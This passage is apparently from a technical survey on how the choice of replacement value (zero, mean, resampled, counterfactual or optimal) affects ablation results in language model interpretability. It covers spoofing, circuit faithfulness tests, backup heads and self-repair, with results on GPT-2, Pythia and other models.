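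They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible output is 50% for each label. If the component's value is replaced with its value on the other input, the model is confidently wrong. In their version the model is completely certain, which makes the loss from this mistake infinite. If it is 99% certain instead, the 50:50 output has a loss of 0.64 and the confident mistake a loss of 4.50. A random resample picks the wrong value half the time, so its average loss is 2.25. If some constant value produces the 50:50 output, spoofing accounts for about 72% of the average loss from resampling.

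### How much of the damage was spoofing

The table gives the results for GPT-2 small. The third column compares the optimal gap with that row's gap for each component and gives the median. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 means the same order.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
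|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample, random | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing caused about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component, 82% of the damage from random resampling and 67% of the damage from using the mean. So if a researcher zeroes a head and the model's answers get much worse, most of that damage could come from misinformation the zero inserted, rather than from removing knowledge the head held.

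*Every Ablation Is a Dose* helps to explain how a zero can insert anything. In it, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons that four larger models use to judge whether a statement is true or false. They placed every replacement value $v$ on a common scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's own value, $a(x')$ is its value on a matched statement of the opposite kind, and $m$ is the midpoint between them. The scale is 1 at the neuron's own value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement, and 0 at the midpoint, where its value supports neither answer. Suppose a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and at 3 on the matched false one. The midpoint is 4, so zero is at −4 on the scale. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore produces a signal for "false" four times as strong as the false statement itself does. On the false statement, zero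 is at +4, so the same edit makes the correct signal four times as strong.

Zero ablation also ranked the components differently from the other methods. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods, because a matched sentence agrees with the original in most respects and so is less likely to introduce conflicting information. Optimal ablation's ranking was closest to the counterfactual ranking, and zero ablation's was furthest from it.

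Counterfactual ablation can still cause spoofing. A head that copies names would presumably copy a name that doesn't appear in the sentence. That might be why the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the optimal one, even though the two are nearly equal for the median component. The average depends mostly on the components with the largest gaps, which may well include the heads that handle names.

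Some rankings are less sensitive to the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that its ranking of backup heads on this task was stable under zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian values.

Li and Janson also tested stored facts, using the larger GPT-2 XL and prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They corrupted the tokens that name the subject, restored the outputs of five consecutive attention layers from the clean run, and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, a common method, no group of five layers restored more than 20.2% at the last token. When they used a tuned constant, layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. The choice of corruption therefore changed how localised the fact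 appeared to be. The peak was high partly because they tuned the constant to maximise recovery in the restored run, but that can't explain why the middle layers recovered less.

### How far the percentages carry over

The 89% figure is for whole heads and MLP blocks in a small model. Spoofing is probably a much smaller part of the damage from zeroing an SAE feature, which is at zero on most tokens. Training can also make zero a neutral value. Li and Janson note that a network trained with dropout, which sets random parts to zero, learns to treat zero as a lack of information, so zero ablation would measure deletion accurately. They see little use in retraining a model for this purpose, because it would produce a different model with more redundancy between its parts.

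A negative clamp sets the feature to −20 where it fires and leaves it at 0 where it doesn't. This is not a total ablation, because the new value still shows whether the topic is present. A later component that could distinguish 10 from 0 may distinguish −20 from 0 just as well. The clamp removes only the information about how strongly the feature fired, so any other effect on the output must come from the new value. The proof that the optimal constant does the least damage also doesn't apply to the clamp.

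### Where the least damaging constant misleads

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure the best performance the model could have achieved on this task without the component. This is a good test of a route claim, the claim that nothing else in the model can produce the answer. If even one constant leaves performance intact, the rest of the model can produce the answer, and the route claim is false. A large gap when the replacement value is zero can't support the route claim in the same way, because a different constant might have done no harm.

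The optimal constant is a worse test of a contribution claim. A model might normally use a head for every answer and still do well when a researcher replaces the head's output with a well-chosen constant. The small optimal gap would then be correct, but it would be little evidence of what the head does in the unedited model. A matched resample tests this more directly, because it shows what changes when the head receives a different name and everything else stays the same.

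The reasoning about spoofing also has a weak point, because Li and Janson tuned the optimal constant on the task. The constant contains no information about the particular sentence, but it can contain information about the task as a whole. For instance, it might strengthen another component that does a similar job. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use, but they think a model is unlikely to have many, because such redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is weaker for this task than for most, since GPT-2 small is known to have backup heads for it. If the constant helps in this way, the gap understates the damage from deletion. The gap can also overstate that damage, because some components may have no neutral value, and then even the best constant inserts some false information. The optimal gap is therefore a firm lower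 limit on the damage from total ablation, but only an estimate of the damage from deletion.

There is some evidence that tuned constants favour right answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as important and replaced the others. On sentences that the full GPT-2 gets wrong, the reduced model chose the right name 90% of the time with tuned constants, compared with 85% for means and 59% for matched resamples. The constants were tuned to reproduce GPT-2's own predictions, including its mistakes. But GPT-2 is wrong on fewer than 1% of these sentences, so its mistakes barely affect the average that the tuning minimises.

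Another possible objection is that the optimal constant may be a value the component never takes, which would violate positivity. Li and Janson reply that almost any edit inside a network is unnatural in this sense. In their view, an unnatural value does no harm if later components respond to it as they would to a natural one, whereas a natural value from the wrong sentence can still cause errors in them. This seems right as an account of damage, but positivity still matters for claims about a component's contribution.

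### The most common value as a replacement

A simpler candidate for a neutral value is the one a neuron takes most often. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replace a neuron's activation with this value, a method they call peak ablation. To find the value, they sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the centre of the fullest bin. Unlike a mean, the peak is close to a value that the neuron actually takes. They reason that ablation removes information and adds noise, a distinction similar to the one between deletion and spoofing, and that the noise should be smallest near a neuron's usual value.

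They overwrote randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of two language models that predict the next word (OPT and Mistral), one that fills in hidden words (RoBERTa) and an image classifier (ViT). The table gives accuracy in percent with half of the neurons overwritten. For resampling, it shows the best of up to three variants.

| Model | Unedited | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
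| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation preserved the most accuracy in the three text models, but often by a small margin. In the image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero were within the noise. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons overwritten, however, zero kept 11.2% accuracy and the peak only 6.4%, and one form of resampling had the lowest prediction loss of all the methods.

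Zero does much better here than in Li and Janson's results, probably because most of these neurons have values spread roughly evenly around zero. Resampling does much worse. Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, while Li and Janson took them from other sentences of the same task. "Resample ablation" can therefore be mild or severe, depending on where the values come from.

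### Zero and mean when cutting a model down

The choice between zero and the mean also affects how many components a task seems to need. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* describes a procedure that goes through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first, ablating one component at a time. If the KL divergence from the original model rises by less than a set threshold, the procedure removes that component permanently. Mean ablation puts a constant vector in the component's place, while zero ablation puts nothing there.

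At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model on all three tasks tested, including the indirect-object task. On completing three-letter acronyms such as "CEO", zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33%, leaving two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and the remaining model was 100% accurate on the test prompts.

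If zero ablation keeps a head that mean ablation discards, the head may matter only for its constant output. A researcher using zero would count the head as necessary for the task, even though a fixed vector could replace it. Li and Subramani still used zero for their main experiments in 2026, but they described it as an arbitrary value and repeated the experiments with means as a check.

However, the mean can make a circuit look too small. On the indirect-object task, mean ablation removed 29% of the model's parameters when only heads could be removed, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points to 100%. The reduced model kept only 57% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The experiment used a single sentence template, in which the name that occurs twice always comes first and the answer always comes second. The means came from sentences with the same template, so they could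 preserve the information that the answer is the second name. The reduced model might score 100% by copying the second name, without checking which name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues had averaged over three-name sentences to keep this kind of information out of the means.

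## Mean against resample replacement in circuits for names and facts

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. The most studied example is the set of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified for the indirect-object task. To test a circuit, researchers often reverse the usual ablation by leaving the circuit intact and overwriting the rest of the model. They call the circuit faithful if most of the behaviour survives.

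For the indirect-object task, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the measure as a share of the full model's margin:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{F(x)_{\text{right}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100\%$$

$M$ is the full model, $F$ is the model with everything outside the circuit overwritten, and the subscripts stand for the raw scores of the right and wrong names. Wang and colleagues recovered 87%. A share above 100% means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative share means it favours the wrong one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also subtracts the score that remains when every component is at its mean, so the circuit's share doesn't include the contribution of the replacement values.

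### Sufficient or necessary

Overwriting a circuit tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and overwriting everything outside it tests whether it is sufficient. If a model looks up a fact in two places and either lookup alone can produce the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A step that every route to the answer shares may be necessary without being sufficient.

Miller and colleagues list four versions of these tests. Two of them start from a matched input with a different answer.

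| Input | Edit | Result if the circuit is right | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Overwrite the circuit | Behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Matched | Give the circuit its values from the original | Behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Original | Overwrite everything else | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Matched | Give everything else its values from the original | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

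A removal claim needs necessity, because another sufficient circuit may remain after a researcher removes the first.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, and found circuits that pass both kinds of test. The models still did their tasks with every node outside the circuits set to its mean, but did much worse with the circuits ablated instead. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 edges (connections between nodes).

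In ordinary models, the set of edges sufficient for a task may be much larger than the set a researcher has to overwrite to disrupt it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large, spread-out circuits for telling living things from objects, yet overwriting just the 20 highest-ranked edges with matched values reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models.

### The indirect-object circuit under other tests

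Miller and colleagues took Wang and colleagues' circuit as given and varied the test. Here are the effects on the share recovered:

| Change to the test | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Resampled values instead of means | Lower |
| Overwriting edges instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Overwriting at every token, not only where the circuit specifies | Lower |
| A larger set of sentences for the mean | Higher |
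| Computing a percentage for each sentence, then averaging | Higher |

The drop from resampling was statistically significant for whole heads but not for edges, which is odd because the edge test keeps less of the model. Overwriting whole heads leaves all the connections among the circuit's heads in place, including ones that Wang and colleagues didn't propose. Perhaps some of those extra connections make the right name less likely.

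The size of the averaging set matters because a mean over one sentence is the same as a resample from that sentence, and enlarging the set gradually turns resampling into mean ablation. In a blog post about the paper *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues suggest that a mean over a few sentences still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a mean over many only destroys information. To reproduce the 87%, they had to use a small set of about four sentences.

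The percentage recovered can also depend on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's margin is 2 on both. The circuit's margins total 4 and the model's total 5, so the circuit recovers 80%. But the percentages for the two sentences are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. In the real data, a few sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands.

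### Which sport an athlete plays

The largest change came from a circuit for recalling facts. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of".

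In their account, the model's first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. The next few MLP blocks look up the sport, and attention heads in later layers carry it to the end of the prompt. The researchers substituted values from an athlete in a different sport to find the heads that matter, and used means to show that most attention heads play little part in the lookup.

Miller and colleagues kept this circuit and overwrote the remaining edges. Accuracy was 0% with resampled values from an athlete in a different sport, far below its level with mean values. When they overwrote the whole model, accuracy was again 0% with resampled values and about 33% with mean values, which is the guessing rate for three sports.

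An invented example shows how this could happen. The prompt names a basketball player. The circuit looks up the sport and adds 2 to its score. Other paths pass on the result of the same lookup, adding another 3, and also add 5 to every sport because the prompt calls for one. A researcher now keeps the circuit and overwrites the other paths:

| Value on the other paths | Baseball | Basketball | Football | Share of margin recovered |
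|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 5 | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| Mean over all three sports | 6 | 8 | 6 | 40% |
| Resampled from a baseball player | 8 | 7 | 5 | −20% |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

The mean keeps the 5 points shared by all the prompts and spreads the other 3 evenly, so the circuit's 2 points determine the answer. The resampled value also keeps the 5 shared points, but it puts the other 3 on baseball, which outweighs the circuit's 2. The circuit contributes the same amount in both runs, but accuracy is 100% with the mean and 0% with the resampled value.

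Replacing with zero also removes the 5 shared points, so a word that isn't a sport might rank first. A researcher who compares only the three sports wouldn't notice this. The worry is realistic, because Google DeepMind's researchers found that Pythia gave a lot of weight to "his" or "her" when they left out the golf example.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The replacement must have pushed the model towards wrong answers, which is spoofing. The score also depends on every replacement coming from a different sport. If the researcher drew athletes at random from all three sports, a third of the draws would match the original athlete's sport, and accuracy would be 33%.

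The circuit in the example is insufficient by this test but still necessary, because the other paths no longer have the correct sport to pass on if the researcher overwrites the lookup. Miller and colleagues report the same pattern in Pythia, where overwriting the circuit itself with either means or resampled values destroyed performance. They therefore don't think the 0% refutes Google DeepMind's account, which was meant to locate the recall, not to list every path that carries the result.

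Even the two sufficiency tests can disagree. Suppose the researcher runs the baseball prompt but gives the circuit its values from the basketball prompt. Paths outside the circuit then pass on "basketball" as well, and the model recovers its full margin. Miller and colleagues warn that restoring a circuit lets its signal travel through edges outside it, while overwriting everything else confines the signal to the circuit.

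### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't have a single correct circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are fully known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses only token positions from a particular edge. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves that information and the edge looks unnecessary, while zero ablation removes it and the edge looks essential.

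Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when earlier researchers graded them against the answer from zero ablation, even though the methods themselves relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the answer from resampling, all three were perfect.

For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever decides that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if the test should take that for granted. A reader of the blog post replied that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, and that someone asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, for instance, should use zero. Miller and colleagues answered that this was their point. They also accepted the correction that a mean over general web text should remove the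 task's context about as well as zero does, so "mean ablation" is incomplete until the researcher names the texts used to compute the mean.

Choosing the replacement value to fit the question seems right, but the question must be specific enough to determine that choice. "Would the model still answer if this component carried nothing specific to virology?" suggests a mean over texts on other subjects. "What would it answer if this component carried its value from a chemistry question?" calls for a matched resample. "Has the model lost its knowledge of virology?" is too vague to determine which ablation to use.

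### Zero and mean when the circuit itself is overwritten

Miller and colleagues mostly overwrote what lies outside a circuit. Li and Subramani overwrote the circuits themselves. Their tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every component's importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made the cut on at least half of its prompts. They then measured necessity on 200 new prompts:

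$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the unedited model}}$$

The random set matches the circuit in size and make-up, to control for general damage. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the accuracy it loses without another task's circuit, in percentage points. Li and Subramani estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated the experiment with single MLP neurons instead of whole components.

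For the repeat with means, they averaged over altered prompts with different answers.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusions still held. Whole-component circuits matter for most tasks but are barely specific to them, while neuron circuits are much more specific. Necessity changed most in the RelP neuron circuits of the two Llama models, falling from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. Li and Subramani describe resample ablation but didn't run it, so we don't know whether the conclusions would also hold with that method.

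One reason for the agreement may be that they overwrote only a small part of each model. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) overwrote most of the edges in several models and found much less agreement. The circuits left in place were built to work with matched values on all the other edges. When means replaced those values, the circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0% in two models and 92% in a third. So means aren't always less disruptive than resampled values, and Senthil Kumar suggests that the choice matters more as researchers overwrite more edges.

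Whether a part appears necessary also depends on how many others a researcher overwrites with it. When Senthil Kumar cut all the edges of a documentation circuit, median accuracy was 0%, compared with 97% after cutting the same number of random edges. Yet only 3% of the circuit's edges mattered when cut alone. If overwriting one edge or feature has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence about whether the set it belongs to is necessary.

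Li and Subramani found a related problem with SAE features in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the indirect-object task, they zeroed the 256 features important on at least half of the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they zeroed the top 10% of features for each prompt, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If facts about biology work the same way, choosing features because they fire often on biology texts could miss the ones that supply a particular answer.

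### Cutting edges to remove toxic text

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023), an early attempt at removal, used ablation to break a circuit in GPT-2 small to try to stop the model from writing toxic text. The paper compares a sufficient set of edges to a path through the model and a necessary set to a cut across it, and Li and colleagues searched for a cut. Their search rewarded good predictions on ordinary web text and bad predictions on toxic forum posts, and penalized each edge removed.

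The search selected 12 of the 11,611 edges when the replacement value was zero and 84 when it was the mean. The replacement value may not be the only cause of this difference, because the zero search also gave more weight to the toxic posts. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 1, and a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Model | Toxicity of continuations | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text |
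|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 |
| 12 edges at zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 |
| 84 edges at the mean | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 |

Both cuts made the model's writing less toxic and did little harm to its other predictions. Fine-tuning the weights for a similar goal nearly eliminated toxic continuations but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage.

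However, Li, Davies and Nadeau define removal as a high loss on the unwanted text, and neither cut achieved that. The loss on toxic text hardly rose with zero replacement and fell slightly with mean replacement. The edited models wrote less toxic text but could still predict it about as well as before, so the results support little beyond a claim about the models' output.

The method worked better on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Cutting about 400 of its 38,000 edges reduced accuracy on new images of a 3 from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. Unlike the 0% for athletes, the 21% is consistent with missing information, but the remaining edges could still carry some information about 3s.

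## Attention heads whose effect depends on the rest of the model

Overwriting an important attention head sometimes hardly changes the model's answer. A clear example is L9H9 in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). On the indirect-object task, it is one of three "name movers", heads that copy the right name to the position where the model predicts the next word. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured L9H9's effect in two ways, and one result was almost nine times the other.

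### Overwriting a head and restoring it

The experiment used 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a task sentence, in which one name occurs twice, and a version of the same sentence with three new names. The outcome was the margin between the right name and the repeated one. The experiment swapped the value of each of the model's 144 heads between the two prompts, in both directions. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the fall in the margin when a head's value on the task sentence is replaced with its value from the three-name version, which is the usual ablation experiment. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the rise in the margin when the head's value from the task sentence is restored on the three-name version. The interaction is the NIE minus the PIE.

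| Head | What it does | PIE | Interaction | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
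| L10H7 | Pushes against the right name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

If we only overwrote heads, L9H9 would look like a minor contributor. L9H6 has the second-largest PIE, but overwriting it improved the margin by 0.473, so it ranks third from last by the effect of overwriting.

Restoring misses different heads. L5H5 and L8H6 matter because later heads use their output, and in a three-name sentence those later heads have no repeated name to act on. The nine heads in the circuit that detect the repeated name and pass on its position are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE.

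### The route around a head

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, there is always a route around any head. Let $h$ be the head's output on the task sentence and $r$ everything else in the stream at that point. Let $h'$ and $r'$ be the same quantities on the three-name version, and let $\Psi$ be the margin that the later layers produce from the sum. Then

$$\text{NIE} = \Psi(r+h) - \Psi(r+h'), \qquad \text{PIE} = \Psi(r'+h) - \Psi(r'+h')$$

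The head's output changes by the same amount in both experiments, and only the surroundings differ, $r$ in one and $r'$ in the other. The two effects can still differ because attention, MLP blocks and normalisation in the later layers all respond to combinations of inputs. If those layers only added up their inputs, the effects would be equal.

In the three-name sentence, little besides L9H9 promotes the right name, so restoring its output has its full effect. In the task sentence, other heads copy the same name while L10H7 suppresses it. Overwriting L10H7 raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the three name movers are removed. Removing the name movers therefore also removes some of the suppression, which probably hides part of the damage.

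### Replacement values close to the original and far from it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{interaction}| \;\leq\; \lVert h-h' \rVert \cdot \lVert r-r' \rVert \cdot K$$

The first factor is the distance between the head's original value and its replacement. The second is how much the surroundings differ between the two prompts. $K$ is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs, and it is zero if the later layers respond linearly. In one dimension, with a constant curvature of 0.1 and surroundings that differ by 4, a replacement 1 unit away gives an interaction of 0.4, and one 3 units away gives 1.2.

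The limit explains why some studies found almost no interaction. On a subject-verb agreement task whose paired prompts differ in one word, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE gave nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.996). On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the paired sentence only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it had three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was 0.15. Vig and colleagues also changed only one word, and found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

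A close pair of prompts isn't always better, though. Swapping the names still leaves one name repeated, so the heads that detect repetition respond similarly to both prompts. With swapped names, ranking by NIE would leave all four heads in L5H5's group out of the top 26. The three-name sentences make those heads visible but produce much larger interactions.

The same algebra holds if a fixed value replaces $h'$. Suppose an SAE feature is at 10. Setting it to 0 moves it 10 units and setting it to −20 moves it 30, so the upper bound on the interaction is three times as high even if the curvature is no greater. The curvature may well be greater, because the region now includes activations the model never produces on its own. The interaction may still be small, but the higher bound means that the effect of a distant value could depend heavily on the prompt.

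Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually from their original value to a natural replacement value, and the interaction rose roughly in proportion to the distance. Ahmad and colleagues went further, pushing neurons well past the value for the opposite answer. Later components responded almost linearly within the natural range, but their response levelled off beyond it. An effect measured at −20 therefore can't simply be scaled down to estimate the feature's effect over its natural range.

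### Why a mean has no pure indirect effect

To measure the PIE, a researcher runs the prompt that supplied the replacement value and inserts the head's value from the original prompt. When the replacement is a mean over 1,000 prompts, no single prompt supplied it, so the PIE and the interaction are undefined. The researcher can still report how far the margin falls under mean ablation, but can't divide that fall into a part due to the head alone and a part that depends on the rest of the model.

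A feature clamped at −20 has the same problem, since no prompt gives it that value. If the feature is set to zero instead, the researcher can usually find a prompt on which it is naturally zero.

Mean ablation can still measure the interaction between two components, because this takes only four runs on one prompt: one with neither component overwritten, one with each overwritten alone, and one with both overwritten. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is above 32. Overwriting one early MLP block of GPT-2 small with its mean lowered the margin by 0.374, and overwriting the next block lowered it by 0.517. Overwriting both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions. Each block partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates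 their combined effect.

### More damage from 26 heads than from all 144

Interactions between groups of heads can be larger than interactions between single components. On the indirect-object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues overwrote the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and then all 144 heads in the model, with values from the three-name sentences.

| Heads overwritten | Fall in the margin |
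|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the two groups acted independently, overwriting all the heads would lower the margin by 6.19. The actual drop is about 2.5 smaller, and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs it was smaller than the drop from overwriting the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name once it is overwritten. Overwriting them as well recovers about 1.08 of the margin.

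Only attention heads move information between tokens, so when all 144 are overwritten, the last token receives no information about the names in the task sentence. That complete loss produces a drop of 3.68. The drop is larger, at 4.75, when most heads still carry information about the sentence. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to how much information an ablation removed, even when every replacement value is a natural one.

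How two heads interact also depends on how they are connected. L5H5 comes before L8H6 in a chain, so overwriting either makes the other less useful. When two heads instead do the same job in parallel, overwriting one makes the other more important.

### Backup heads and self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the model still usually gave the right name. They called the heads that contributed more after the removal "backup name movers" and listed eight of them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

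Later researchers found such "self-repair" in other models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts, overwriting one attention layer at a time with values from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of teaching models to cope with missing parts.

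Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, overwrote the outputs of single heads on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Part of it seems to occur because a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before predicting a word. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

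The strength of the rescaling depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the residual stream shrank on 100% of tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the correct word, even though the head had been supporting that word. A weak result from zero ablation may therefore be partly due to the choice of zero as the replacement value.

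#### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair comes from counterweights, components that already oppose a strong signal in normal use, rather than from backups that stay idle until another component fails. In their account, when an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, so the output falls less than expected.

To test this on their true-or-false task, they varied the signal from its normal strength to its value for the opposite answer and measured how each later component's contribution changed. The contribution of a backup, which switches on after a failure, should stay flat and then rise at some point, while a counterweight's should change in proportion to the signal throughout. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded clearly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted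 the responses at two others fairly well. Some counterweights' contributions passed zero and began to support the answer, which could easily be mistaken for a backup switching on.

On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This fits with *Copy Suppression* (2023), which found that two heads that lower the correct name's score, L10H7 and L11H10, account for 39% of the self-repair after the name-mover heads are removed.

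Weaker suppression from heads like these accounts for only part of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten heads that retrieve the answer are zeroed in GPT-2 XL, self-repair restores 0.97 of the margin. Components outside the known suppressing heads supply 0.51 of that. Some of these components may be counterweights whose contribution has gone past zero, but the size of their contribution can't show whether they are, because the two explanations differ in the shape of the response.

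The eight documented backup heads also differ from one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. L11H2 changed the most. It lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are removed. This change of 0.60 is more than half of the eight heads' total of about 1.06. The head that compensates most for the loss is therefore one that normally lowers the margin, as Ahmad and colleagues' account would predict.

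### What patching one head at a time can't distinguish

A head that raises the margin by 0.5 when tested alone may not do so after an earlier head has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why experiments on single heads generally can't check whether it would.

Take an early head A that feeds a later head B, and describe each head's output by one number, $a$ and $b$. Suppose $a$ is normally 0 and B computes $b = a/2$. Here are two rival accounts of how the margin $Y$ depends on the heads:

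$$Y_1 = b, \qquad Y_2 = b + a\left(b - \tfrac{a}{2}\right)$$

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite A, let B respond | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite B only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
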